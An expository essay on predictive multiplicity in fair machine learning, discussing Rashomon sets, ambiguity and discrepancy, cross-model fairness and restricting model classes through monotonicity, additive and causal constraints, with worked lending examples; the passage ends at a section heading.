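# Restricting the model class to reduce predictive multiplicity in fair machine learning

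## Equally accurate models that decide differently about the same person

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for some of the people in it. It is common in machine learning. Suppose a bank has two models for predicting whether loan applicants will repay, and both are right equally often on the records of past customers. For one applicant, model A predicts default and model B predicts repayment, so whether she gets the loan depends on which model the bank uses.

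The bank's records describe each past customer by *features*, such as income, existing debts and length of credit history, and by a *label*, here whether the customer repaid. A *classifier* is a rule that predicts the label from the features. A developer first chooses a *model class*, the set of classifiers to consider. This could be all linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, or all decision trees of depth at most 7, which sort people by up to seven yes-or-no questions in a row. A computer then searches the class for a classifier with low *error*, the share of people whose label it gets wrong.

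A search for the most accurate model may not produce a single best one, and a developer has little reason to insist on one. A model that makes a few more mistakes than the best on old records may make fewer on new applicants. For that reason, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, consider it indefensible to discard a model over a small difference in training error. The usual practice is to set a *tolerance*, ε, which is how much worse than some reference a model can be and still count as equally good.

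### Measuring the disagreement

The models that pass this test form the *Rashomon set*, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. For a model class H and a reference model h₀, it is

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }.

The reference is usually the most accurate model in the class, as in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). The definition in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) allows any reference model that performs satisfactorily. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, use no reference and admit every model whose average loss is below a set level. The cutoff can therefore be *relative*, moving with the best model in the class, or *fixed*, and the difference matters only when the class changes.

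Predictive multiplicity occurs when at least two models in the Rashomon set give different predictions for the same person. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction differs under at least one model in the set. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that can change when one model in the set replaces another. *Self-consistency*, which is defined for a single person, is the probability that two models drawn at random from a set give that person the same prediction. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for models that one training procedure produces from different samples of data. Singh and Castillo extended it to any finite set of models, and their version is the one to use for a Rashomon set.

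A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose the bank has a third model, C, and tries all three on ten applicants. It lends to all ten, whatever the models predict, so that it can learn who repays. The woman from the opening is person 4.

| Person | What happened | Model A | Model B | Model C | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | 1 |
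| 2 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | 1 |
| 3 | repaid | approve | approve | approve | 1 |
| 4 | repaid | refuse | approve | approve | 1/3 |
| 5 | repaid | approve | refuse | approve | 1/3 |
| 6 | repaid | approve | approve | refuse | 1/3 |
| 7 | defaulted | approve | approve | refuse | 1/3 |
| 8 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | approve | 1/3 |
| 9 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 |
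| 10 | defaulted | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 |

The three models are identical on the aggregate figures a bank would normally look at. Each is wrong about two people in ten and approves six applicants, one of whom defaults. If no model in the class has a lower error, all three belong to the Rashomon set even at a tolerance of zero.

Five of the ten people (4 to 8) get a different answer depending on the model, so ambiguity is 50%. Swapping A for B changes the outcome for two people (4 and 5). Swapping A for C changes it for four (4, 6, 7 and 8), and so does swapping B for C (5, 6, 7 and 8). The largest change is four people out of ten, so discrepancy is 40%. Cooper and colleagues calculate self-consistency as 1 − 2mn / ((m + n)(m + n − 1)), where m models predict one label for a person and n predict the other. A split of two to one gives 1 − 4/6, or 1/3, and the average over the ten people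 is about 0.67. None of these measures depends on who actually repaid, so a set of models can be perfectly self-consistent about someone and still be wrong.

Marx and colleagues measure ambiguity and discrepancy against a baseline, normally the model a developer would deploy, whereas the definitions above compare any two models in the set. With yes-or-no predictions, ambiguity is the same under both approaches, because when two models disagree about someone, one of them must disagree with the baseline. Discrepancy can be larger when comparing any two models, but never more than twice as large.

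Accuracy limits discrepancy. Wherever two yes-or-no models disagree, one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree about more people than their errors add up to. Marx and colleagues put the bound at twice the baseline's error plus ε. In the table, that is 40%, and models A and C reach it because they never err on the same person. This limit doesn't apply to ambiguity, since every further model can add new disputed people. In a toy example from Marx and colleagues, 100 people are described by two yes-or-no features, and no linear classifier can get everyone right. Four linear classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different quarter of the people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, but across all four, all 100 are disputed.

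All these counts depend on the threshold a developer sets between yes and no. Hsu and Calmon point out that two models may give a person nearly equal scores, such as 0.49 and 0.51, that fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Models can also reach the same decisions from very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions throughout an artificial data set but put one individual's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. The yes-or-no measures suit a bank that only approves or refuses applicants, but a bank that sets interest rates by risk score should look at how the scores differ.

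### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of this disagreement comes from having finite data. A bank that had served a different few thousand customers would have fitted a somewhat different model. Cooper and colleagues simulated this by fitting 100 logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability) to random resamples of one data set on criminal reoffending. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split evenly on another. When the researchers used random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, about half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin toss. They did not filter their models by accuracy, so these are not strictly Rashomon sets, but the models came from an ordinary training procedure and any of them might have been used.

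Noise in the outcomes is a separate reason that equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Two applicants can look alike in every recorded feature, yet one repays while the other falls ill and cannot. No classifier using only those features can get both right, and errors of this kind keep even the best model well short of perfect. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) distinguish information that no data set can capture because the world is too complex from information missing only because the sample is finite. Better data and better algorithms can recover some of the second kind, but the applicant's illness belongs to the first.

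Random steps in training are another source of disagreement. A neural network starts from random weights, sees its training examples in a random order, and often undergoes dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one of these at a time, holding the others fixed, and trained 100 networks for each condition. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks that performed nearly as well as the best one, but those networks disagreed more. Varying the data order or dropout pattern tended to leave more such networks, and these mostly agreed with each other. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, and reducing that number may not reduce disagreement. The data sets contained spoken letters, waveforms and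 pictures of clothes rather than decisions about people, so the mechanism should apply to lending better than the sizes of the effects do.

The last source of multiplicity is that accuracy leaves out much of what people want from a model. A bank may want one that never penalises an applicant for earning more, or one that bases refusals on things an applicant can change. A training procedure that counts only errors cannot distinguish such a model from an equally accurate one that lacks the desired property. Researchers call this *underspecification*. Which model results then depends on whatever choices the developer happens to make. Ganesh and colleagues sort these choices into intentional ones, conventional ones that follow habit in the field, and arbitrary ones such as the seed of the random number generator, and add that most real choices mix all three.

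Improving accuracy does not reliably reduce disagreement between models. In theory, a given set of features has one best possible predictor, and models that get close enough to it must also be close to each other. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) prove a version of this claim in *Model Multiplicity* and explain why it helps so little in practice. Real models are far from the best predictor, and developers often gain accuracy by moving to a more flexible model class, whose members change more with each new sample or seed. A bank can therefore end up with better predictions overall and more people whose prediction depends on chance.

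In experiments on artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that equally accurate models gave more conflicting predictions for minority groups and for people who were both unusual and close to the line between approval and refusal. Predictions also conflicted more when the two outcomes overlapped more in the data.

### From Breiman to the recidivism studies

Statisticians had already noticed that different models can fit the same data about equally well, but Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect. Breiman's simplest example is a regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best while differing on which variables matter. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could also produce quite a different decision tree with almost the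 same test error. Breiman then trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

Breiman worried about explanation. If many equations fit the data equally well, finding one of them does not show how nature produced the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, still reads the effect as one of Breiman's main arguments against statisticians who claim to model the process behind the data. The person affected by a prediction hardly figures in this argument.

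Marx and colleagues studied how competing models treat individuals, using eight data sets from three studies of people in the US criminal justice system, with between 5,380 and 114,522 records each. The labels recorded whether a person was later rearrested or, in one case, failed to appear in court. For each data set, they looked for the linear classifier with the lowest training error to use as a baseline. They then searched for rival models using integer programming, an optimisation method that can certify that no better solution exists, rather than by sampling. To find discrepancy, they searched for the linear classifier that agreed with the baseline least while keeping its error within the tolerance. To find ambiguity, they fitted, for each person, the most accurate classifier that contradicted the baseline about that person, and counted how often its error stayed within the tolerance.

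Their best-known result concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool used in US courts, and uses records compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The best linear classifier had a test error of 33.4%. Replacing it with a model whose error was within one percentage point could change the prediction for 17% of people (the discrepancy), and 44% of people received the opposite prediction from at least one such model (the ambiguity). In one case, the competing model had the same training and test error as the baseline to one decimal place. Ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets, so its severity in one setting is a poor guide to its severity in another.

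The search method greatly affected the results. When Marx and colleagues used the less computationally demanding method of fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the same COMPAS data. A low figure from a handful of trained models is therefore weak evidence that people won't receive conflicting predictions. However, ambiguity is a worst-case measure. A single model with a different prediction is enough to count a person as disputed, even in an enormous set, so the 44% figure doesn't show how many models disagreed about each person.

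Findings about race differ, perhaps partly because studies measure multiplicity differently. On a COMPAS data set about violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people. Cooper and colleagues, who measured self-consistency in random forests on COMPAS data, found practically no difference between racial groups. The two studies also used different model classes, so it would be rash to treat either result as general.

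### What the refused applicant can object to

Person 4 asks why the bank refused her, and the bank can point to her short credit history, which weighs heavily in model A. She then asks why the bank uses model A. Black and colleagues argue that the traditional answer, that it is the most accurate model, only ever worked because people assumed that accuracy singled out one model. Once she knows that model B is equally accurate, accuracy gives her no reason why the bank should judge her by model A. On their reading, US lending law would not help her much either. A lender has to explain an individual refusal, but it has to justify how it makes decisions only when someone shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

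Credit scoring may already produce such disagreements at scale. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three US credit bureaus. If the bureaus hold similar information and predict about equally well, multiplicity probably explains much of the gap. Black and colleagues also discuss Creel and Hellman's view that an arbitrary refusal does real wrong only when every lender uses the same algorithm and the applicant has nowhere else to go. On this view, some disagreement between lenders is good because it gives rejected applicants a chance elsewhere.

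Multiplicity also lets a developer choose among equally accurate models on other grounds, such as how easy they are to understand or how equally they treat demographic groups. Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down such criteria in advance, give reasons for each, and consider only the models that satisfy them. The applicant would then get an answer to her question, but the criteria might not single out one model. When Marx and colleagues used a group fairness criterion to break ties on the COMPAS data, 102 competing models were still within one percent of the best on that criterion.

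Another response is to narrow the model class, using knowledge of the social setting and of how the data arose. A bank might allow only models in which a higher income never lowers a credit score. If every good model left in the class then gave the same prediction for any given person, a condition called *cross-model fairness*, person 4 could no longer point to an equally good model in that class that would have approved her. Can restricting the class make individual outcomes this consistent, and how much accuracy would be lost?

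## Cross-model fairness and the case for restricting the model class

The proposal to narrow the model class comes from *Cross-model Fairness* (Sokol, Kull and colleagues, 2022). Sokol and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2022 as *Ethical and Fairness Implications of Model Multiplicity*, revised it three times up to July 2024, and published it in the *ACM Journal on Responsible Computing*. They start from a refused applicant's complaint that an equally accurate model would have approved her. They then examine what would be lost by granting every such complaint, find that the loss is usually large, and conclude that developers should narrow the model class so that applicants have fewer alternative models to cite.

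### Equivalent models and disputable regions

Sokol and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions in which everyone wants the same answer, such as a loan or parole. They take a family of models, F, built with one algorithm from one set of training data. The developer can limit the family further, for example to trees of at most a certain depth. Two models in it are equivalent if they perform equally well on a fixed set of people with known outcomes. If a is the required accuracy, the equivalent models are

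F(a) = { f in F : accuracy(f) = a }.

The existence of several models in F(a) is what they call *utility-based model multiplicity*. (They write ε for the level of accuracy, which is a different quantity from the tolerance ε of a Rashomon set.)

A Rashomon set has only a lower limit on accuracy, whereas F(a) also has an upper one. Suppose a bank's model is correct for 80% of people and refuses an applicant, while another model is correct for 82% and approves her. The second model is not equivalent under this definition, although it gives her stronger grounds for complaint than an equally accurate model would. A looser version of the definition admits any accuracy within a small distance δ of a. In their experiments, Sokol and colleagues instead rounded the accuracies and grouped models with the same rounded accuracy into *performance bands*.

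The choice of performance measure also affects which models count as equivalent. In one of the paper's artificial examples, several linear classifiers each make two mistakes about 100 people, so all are 98% accurate. One wrongly refuses two people, two others each wrongly approve two, and another makes one mistake of each kind. A bank that cares more about bad loans than missed customers would not consider them all equal. It would still rate the two classifiers that each wrongly approve two people as equal, although they do not wrongly approve the same two.

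The *disputable region* is the part of the feature space where at least two equivalent models disagree:

D(a) = { x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in F(a) }.

The disputable region can include any possible combination of features, even ones that nobody in the data has. In another of the paper's examples, three linear classifiers classify everyone in the validation set correctly but draw different boundaries through the empty space between the two groups. Ambiguity on the existing records is zero, yet the models could disagree about a new applicant who falls in that space. The shape of the region depends on the model class. Decision trees split on one feature at a time, so their disputable regions are made of boxes, while polynomial classifiers produce more complicated shapes.

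A model in F(a) is *cross-model fair* towards a group of people if, for each person in the group, every other model in F(a) gives the same prediction. Like ambiguity and self-consistency, this doesn't depend on actual outcomes, so a developer can check it with new applicants. Under this definition, a deployed model's fairness depends on other models that the developer may never have trained. Sokol and colleagues accept that this is a heavy burden, but argue that it is justified because people subject to these decisions have little power compared with the organisations that collect the data and build the models. They concede that the effort may only be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

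### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

When equivalent models disagree about a person, Sokol and colleagues think that person should get the better outcome. They compare this to the presumption of innocence and to William Blackstone's principle that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. The models are like jurors, and a split vote means the evidence isn't convincing enough to justify the worse outcome. Marx and colleagues had already suggested that developers consider favourable predictions for people whose models conflict, but they didn't base a definition of fairness on this idea.

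Sokol and colleagues notice a weakness in the jury analogy. A single model that approves someone is enough to decide the case, even if nearly all the others refuse. They suggest looking at the proportion of models on each side and the reasons for their decisions, but set no threshold. Another difference is that a court picks a fixed number of jurors before the trial, whereas a model class can contain an enormous number of models, and somebody can search for one that gives the decision they want.

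The analogy also works better for some decisions than others. Singh and Castillo make a similar argument about predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, using the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a person's future behaviour before release, so they argue that doubt is part of the assessment. They also base their argument on the punitive nature of these assessments, in which the prisoner is harmed if the risk is overestimated. A bank that refuses a loan, by contrast, withholds a benefit. If it wrongly approves someone, it loses money and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't pay, so doubt alone is a weaker reason to approve a loan than to avoid a punishment.

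### What happens when every complaint succeeds

To grant every complaint at once, Sokol and colleagues define a *fair-by-design classifier*, f*. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, it is

f*(x) = the largest f(x) among all f in F(a).

f* approves anyone whom at least one equivalent model approves. It often lies outside the original class, since combining several straight boundaries this way can produce a bent one. It isn't cross-model fair in the sense just defined, because it disagrees with some of the equivalent models about people in the disputable region. But it does guarantee that nobody can find a model in F(a) that would treat them better.

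In the earlier loan example, models A, B and C each approve six of the ten applicants, including five of the six who repaid and one of the four who defaulted, so each is 80% accurate. The fair-by-design classifier approves persons 1 to 8, who include all six who repaid and two who defaulted. Its accuracy is still 80%, because it approves one more applicant who repaid and one more who defaulted.

The first of the paper's two propositions generalises this example. *Recall* is the share of people with a good outcome whom a model approves, and *specificity* is the share of people with a bad outcome whom it refuses. According to Proposition 1, the recall of f* is at least as high as that of any model in F(a), and its specificity is no higher. This is because f* approves everyone whom at least one model in the set approves, so switching from any model f in the set to f* can turn refusals into approvals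 but never the reverse. People who would repay keep any approval they had from f, so recall can't fall. People who would default also keep theirs, so specificity can't rise.

The proof doesn't use the fact that the models are equally accurate, so it holds for any set of models. It also doesn't establish how accuracy changes. Among the applicants whom f refuses and another model approves, the new classifier gains a correct decision for each one who would repay and loses one for each who would default. Accuracy therefore rises if this group contains more repayers than defaulters, and falls if it contains fewer.

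Proposition 2 concerns the extreme case where, for every possible person, at least one model in F(a) predicts approval. Then f* approves everyone, so its recall is 100%, its specificity is 0%, and its accuracy equals the share of people with a good outcome, however accurate the original models were.

Sokol and colleagues connect this danger with highly flexible classes, but a few simple models are enough to create it. In the toy example from Marx and colleagues, four linear classifiers each classify 75 of 100 people correctly, and each person gets approval from at least one of them. f* would therefore approve all 100 people and be right only about the 50 who have the good outcome. The danger depends on how flexible the class is relative to the data and the number of mistakes its models may make.

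Their own illustration uses a *k-nearest neighbours* classifier, which finds the k people in the training data most similar to an applicant and follows the majority of their labels. They allow it one mistake among 100 people. With k = 1, the prediction copies a single training record, so someone who could alter the training data could get any refused applicant approved by placing one approved record next to them. If the refusal was correct, this approval is the one permitted mistake. Since this can be done for any refused applicant, f* has to approve everyone. Sokol and colleagues suggest a constraint such as k ≥ 42, under which one record is only one of at least 42 votes.

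The figure of 42 neighbours is only illustrative, since nothing about lending makes it the right number. The example also depends on changing the training data, although their definition of a family keeps the training data fixed. Once the data, k and the measure of similarity are fixed, this algorithm essentially produces one model. The example is therefore better evidence against specifying the family loosely than against flexible algorithms as such.

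### The OpenML study

Sokol and colleagues wanted to know how often equivalent models disagree when they were not built to study disagreement. They used OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. For each of three data sets common in fairness research, they collected the recorded runs of the best-performing workflow (a learning algorithm together with its data preparation). Two of the data sets concern credit, and the third, Adult, contains US census records labelled by income.

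| Data set | Learning algorithm | Recorded runs | People in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | gradient-boosted trees | 442 | 69 |
| German Credit | random forest | 102,306 | 100 |
| Adult | AdaBoost with decision trees | 411 | 4,885 |

All three algorithms combine many decision trees. Each run split the data into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time for testing. Sokol and colleagues grouped the models by test accuracy and measured ambiguity and discrepancy within each group. Both measures compare models with equal accuracy, either exactly or after rounding, rather than models close to the best one.

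The most accurate models often agreed. On the test set examined in most detail, all the models in the top band for Credit Approval made identical predictions, as did all those for German Credit. But the 36 Credit Approval models with an accuracy of 93% produced 12 different sets of decisions about the same 69 people. Across the three data sets, ambiguity rose steeply below the top band and peaked at between 40% and 90%. Discrepancy varied widely, with many pairs of models in the same band making identical decisions and others differing about a substantial share of people.

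The peaks of up to 90% occur among less accurate models, many of which a bank would have no reason to use, so they don't show that 90% of applicants could contest a well-built model. The bands also contain different numbers of models, and adding models to a band can raise ambiguity but never lower it. The most accurate models may therefore agree partly because there are few of them. Even so, Sokol and colleagues point out that developers don't always know how far their model is from the best one available, and those with a poor model may face far more disagreement than they expect. They also found that ambiguity could stay about the same over a wide range of accuracy, so a developer could improve a mediocre model for some time without reducing the number of people it treats inconsistently.

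The results for Adult depend heavily on which models count as equally accurate. With 4,885 people in a test set, one extra mistake changes accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points, which is enough to put a model in a different band. The 25 most accurate models fell into 16 bands, so few had an exact equal for comparison. Across all 25, the models disagreed about 586 people, or 12% of the test set. Sokol and colleagues then widened the bands by rounding accuracy, with the following effect.

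| How they grouped the Adult models | Number of bands | Range of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| exact accuracy | 185 | 0–25% |
| rounded to three decimal places | 57 | 0–35% |
| rounded to two decimal places | 9 | 0–50% |

The models and people are the same in every row. Merging two bands keeps all the old disagreements and can add new ones between models that were in different bands, so the highest ambiguity can't fall, and here it doubled. An applicant's chance of finding an equally good model that approves her can therefore depend on how the bank rounds.

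Finally, Sokol and colleagues built the fair-by-design classifier, f*, for each band and compared its accuracy with that of the band's models. It was nearly always less accurate, by up to about 15%. The exception was German Credit, where 70% of people have the favourable label, so approving everyone would be right 70% of the time. There, f* was more accurate than the original models in bands with an accuracy below 70% and less accurate in bands above it. In Adult, only about 24% have the favourable label, but f* lost far less accuracy than approving everyone would. However, the collections contain only the models that people happened to train. A search of the whole class could find models that approve people whom all the collected models reject, and specificity would then fall further or stay the same.

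Singh and Castillo later tried the same rule on prisoners in Catalonia and got a better result. They built 78 simple scoring models with monotonicity constraints and classed a person as low-risk if any model did. For 1,881 people released in 2019, this *lowest-risk policy* had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with an average of 64.6% for scoring models fitted without regard to differences between demographic groups. The policy also had a higher balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) than taking a majority vote or picking a model at random for each person. But it missed 31.1% of those who reoffended, while the other scoring models missed an average of 17.0%.

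Singh and Castillo give two reasons for this success. Most people don't reoffend, so a lenient rule is more likely to be right, much as in German Credit. The training data also made the models overpredict reoffending. A person counts as a non-reoffender only after five years, so for the most recent years the data included reoffenders but no non-reoffenders. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data. Leniency partly corrected the resulting bias, so a bank whose models aren't biased towards refusal shouldn't expect the same gain.

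### From too many rivals to a smaller class

The case for restricting the model class can be set out in four steps:

1. A flexible model class contains more equally good rivals to the deployed model than a simple class does.
2. Someone refused by the deployed model has a legitimate complaint if one of those rivals would have approved them.
3. Granting every such complaint ruins the classifier.
4. Developers should therefore limit the rivals, using rules that fit the social context and the process that produced the data.

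The claim about flexible classes is partly a matter of logic. If one class contains another and the required accuracy stays fixed, the larger class has all the rivals of the smaller one and possibly more. But developers usually choose between different algorithms, where neither class contains the other, and the OpenML study can't settle that comparison because it has only one workflow for each data set. Sokol and colleagues suspect that the flexibility of AdaBoost explains the erratic results on Adult, but say they would need further analysis to confirm it.

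Later evidence gives the claim some support. In *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025) trained six kinds of model on 21 data sets under many different settings and recorded the largest share of predictions that changed when they moved away from an algorithm's default settings. This share averaged 61.5% for a form of gradient boosting, 21.0% for random forests and 13.9% for single decision trees, which fits the idea that flexible models disagree more. But a linear method averaged 20.2%, more than single trees, and k-nearest neighbours, the algorithm in Sokol and colleagues' warning, had the lowest figure, 4.4%. The problem in that warning came from tampering with the training data, whereas Cavus and colleagues varied k and left the data unchanged.

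These averages don't hold accuracy fixed, so some of the changes come from settings that made a model less accurate. The number of settings also varied between algorithms, and trying more of them makes an extreme result more likely. Cavus and colleagues separately examined models with equal performance, using data sets they had selected because such models disagreed on them. Boosting again showed a wider range of behaviour. This is closer to the comparison required for the argument, but the choice of data sets makes it hard to say how common the pattern is.

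Whether a rival model gives someone a legitimate complaint is a moral question that no experiment can settle. Ambiguity measures how many people could complain, but not whether anyone owes them an answer. The earlier point about competing lenders also applies to hiring, where Ganesh and colleagues suggest that some arbitrariness may be acceptable. The complaint is stronger in a parole hearing, because the prisoner can't go to another parole board. For Sokol and colleagues, the complaint also depends on the developer having no good reason to prefer the deployed model. If the bank can give such a reason, the existence of a rival model no longer shows that the bank's choice was arbitrary.

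The claim that granting every complaint ruins the classifier has the most direct evidence, but "ruins" overstates most of what Sokol and colleagues observed. Proposition 2 proves that the classifier becomes useless in the extreme case. In practice, they found accuracy losses of up to about 15% and some gains, while Singh and Castillo found no loss. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since it treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. Anyone who takes Blackstone's principle seriously rejects this equal weighting in criminal justice and would accept some loss of accuracy to avoid wrongful refusals.

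Sokol and colleagues prefer to restrict the model class with rules that people can understand and justify, such as monotonicity in a chosen feature. Developers can also reduce the number of rival models by purely technical means, such as pruning decision trees, penalising large numbers of features, or breaking ties in accuracy by comparing precision (the share of approvals that turn out well) and then recall. Sokol and colleagues regard choosing a model by such performance measures as a stopgap, because it is unlikely to have a basis in the problem the model is meant to solve.

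Their own definition provides a good reason for this preference. A class that contains a single model is automatically cross-model fair, since there is no other model whose predictions could differ. A bank could fix the seed of its random number generator, declare that its class consists of whatever model came out, and pass the test. The refused applicant would be no better off, and could reasonably ask why the bank chose that class. The bank would have an answer if it had a rule that higher income may never lower a credit score, because the rule excludes some rival models and also provides a reason for excluding them. Sokol and colleagues expect developers to move towards such rules because people who find a rival model could challenge their decisions.

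They recommend this remedy without testing it. They never fit the same kind of model to the same data with and without a contextual rule, and they don't list such a comparison as future work. It would need to measure how many people the models still disagree about after the restriction and how much the restriction reduces accuracy. The remaining models might disagree about nearly as many people as before. The restriction might also reduce accuracy more than the fair-by-design classifier does, in which case a bank that cared only about accuracy and complaints would do better to grant every complaint.

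## What makes a restriction grounded in social context

A bank can restrict its model class in many ways, but only some of them help explain to an applicant why they were refused. *Technical* limits control how flexible a model can be. Sokol and colleagues list several, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the highest power in a polynomial, and the number of people in each leaf (end point) of a decision tree. *Regularisation*, which penalises complexity during training, is another. *Performance-based* limits, such as tie-breaks on precision and recall, rank models by additional measures. *Contextual* restrictions, such as the bank's rule about income, rest on knowledge of the social setting or the data-generating process.

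A contextual restriction must meet two conditions. The developer can justify it without looking at which model scores best, and it reflects a claim about the world or about what may count as a reason for a decision. A tree depth of 7 meets neither condition if a bank chose it because it gave the best validation accuracy. If the bank chose the same depth in advance to save computing time, it meets the first condition but not the second, because the choice has nothing to do with borrowers. Ranking models by recall is a closer call, because it can express a judgment that wrongful refusals are worse than wrongful approvals. But that judgment concerns how many mistakes a model makes, not its reasons for refusing someone, and a different sample of customers could change which models are kept. The income rule doesn't depend on the sample in this way, because a developer can check it by examining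 the model alone, without knowing who repaid.

The same constraint can be technical in one bank and contextual in another. Wang and Gupta (2020) note in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* that statisticians have long used monotonicity as a form of regularisation, to improve predictions on new cases. A bank that tried the constraint on every feature and kept it wherever test accuracy rose would be using it technically. A bank that wrote down the income rule and the reasons for it before training might end up with an identical model, and only a record of those reasons would show that its constraint was contextual.

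### Four ways to restrict a model

| Restriction | Example for a lender | Models it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A higher income never lowers the score | Any model whose score falls anywhere as income rises, other features held fixed |
| Exclusion of a feature | The model may not use marital status | Any model whose score can change when only marital status changes |
| Additive form | Each feature adds or subtracts its own points | Any model in which the effect of one feature depends on another |
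| Causal structure | Sex may affect the score only through income | Any model in which sex affects the score by another route |

**Monotonicity.** Wang and Gupta write a model as f(x, z), where z is the feature of interest and x stands for all the others. The model is monotonically increasing in z if

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

For a feature that should only count against someone, the inequality is reversed. Because x stays the same on both sides, the rule compares an applicant with a hypothetical applicant who earns more but is otherwise identical. It doesn't guarantee that richer applicants score higher than poorer ones who differ in other ways. The rule can also be unsuitable when one feature is calculated from another. If a model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, raising income while holding the ratio fixed means that debt rises too, so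 it is no longer obvious that the score should go up.

In a linear model, the effect of income is a single weight, so the developer only has to require that this weight is not negative. If all the accurate linear models already satisfy this rule, it removes none of them. Flexible models can satisfy the rule for some inputs and break it for others. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network on 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two features, undergraduate grades and the score on the law school admission test. Among students with a test score of 15, the network scored a grade average of 2.7 higher than one of 3.5. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also penalised some students for better results, as did an additive model without constraints. An additive model with constraints did not. The test accuracies of all four models were within 0.2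 percentage points of each other, so accuracy alone would not have exposed the problem.

For boosted trees, developers usually rely on their software to enforce the monotonicity rule. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of credit-risk models, covers XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. In each library, the developer marks a numeric feature as increasing, decreasing or unconstrained, and the library restricts the splits it makes while building a tree. Suppose income is marked as increasing, and a tree splits applicants at an income of 30,000, giving 0.2 points to those below and 0.6 to those above. The library can accept this split but would reject one with the two values swapped.

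Checking each split separately is not enough, however. A later split on credit history might raise some of the lower earners to 0.7, and a person with a long history would then lose points by earning more. One remedy is to bound the leaves after the income split. The library takes the midpoint, 0.4, as the maximum for every leaf on the lower-income side and the minimum for every leaf on the higher-income side. Every tree then obeys the rule, so their sum does too.

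These bounds are stricter than they need to be. Leaves of 0.45 and 0.6 would also be in the right order, but the midpoint rule forbids the 0.45. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) presents two alternatives to the method LightGBM used at the time. On the Adult census data, the better one reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% later. The gain is small, but two banks with the same written rule can be searching different sets of trees if their software enforces it differently. Part of the restriction then comes from the software and has no basis in lending.

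Excluding a feature is the easiest restriction to impose, since the developer just deletes a column. But the restricted class still includes any model that recovers the missing information from other columns. A bank that deletes age but keeps length of credit history can still tell many young applicants from old ones.

**Additive form.** A *generalised additive model* has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

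where E[y] is the predicted probability and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. In a linear model, each f is a straight line, whereas here it can be any curve. The developer can plot each curve, check its direction and redraw it if necessary.

An additive model cannot represent interactions between features, and some interactions are real. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia and found that risk rose with age among patients without cancer but was highest for the youngest among those with cancer. They therefore added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features.

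Sokol and colleagues consider constraints on a model's form especially promising because they also make models easier to interpret. But interpretability is not a claim about borrowers, so it does not by itself ground a restriction in social context. An additive form is grounded in this way only if the bank has reason to think that the features act separately, or believes that it owes each applicant reasons that do not depend on combinations of features.

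To base a restriction on **causal structure**, the developer draws a graph with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences, then decides which paths to the score to allow. A bank might accept that sex affects income and that income affects repayment, and so let sex influence the score only through income. Deleting sex from the data would not achieve this, because job titles or spending patterns could still indicate a person's sex. *Counterfactual fairness* is a strict restriction of this kind. As Wang and Gupta describe it, changing a protected attribute while holding fixed everything it does not influence must not alter the distribution of the model's outputs.

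To apply such a rule, the developer needs to know what an applicant's other features would have been if the attribute had been different. Sokol and colleagues warn that this hypothetical applicant may be ill-defined, because an attribute like ethnicity influences so many of a person's other characteristics. They think causal methods solve only part of the problem.

### Factual and normative grounds

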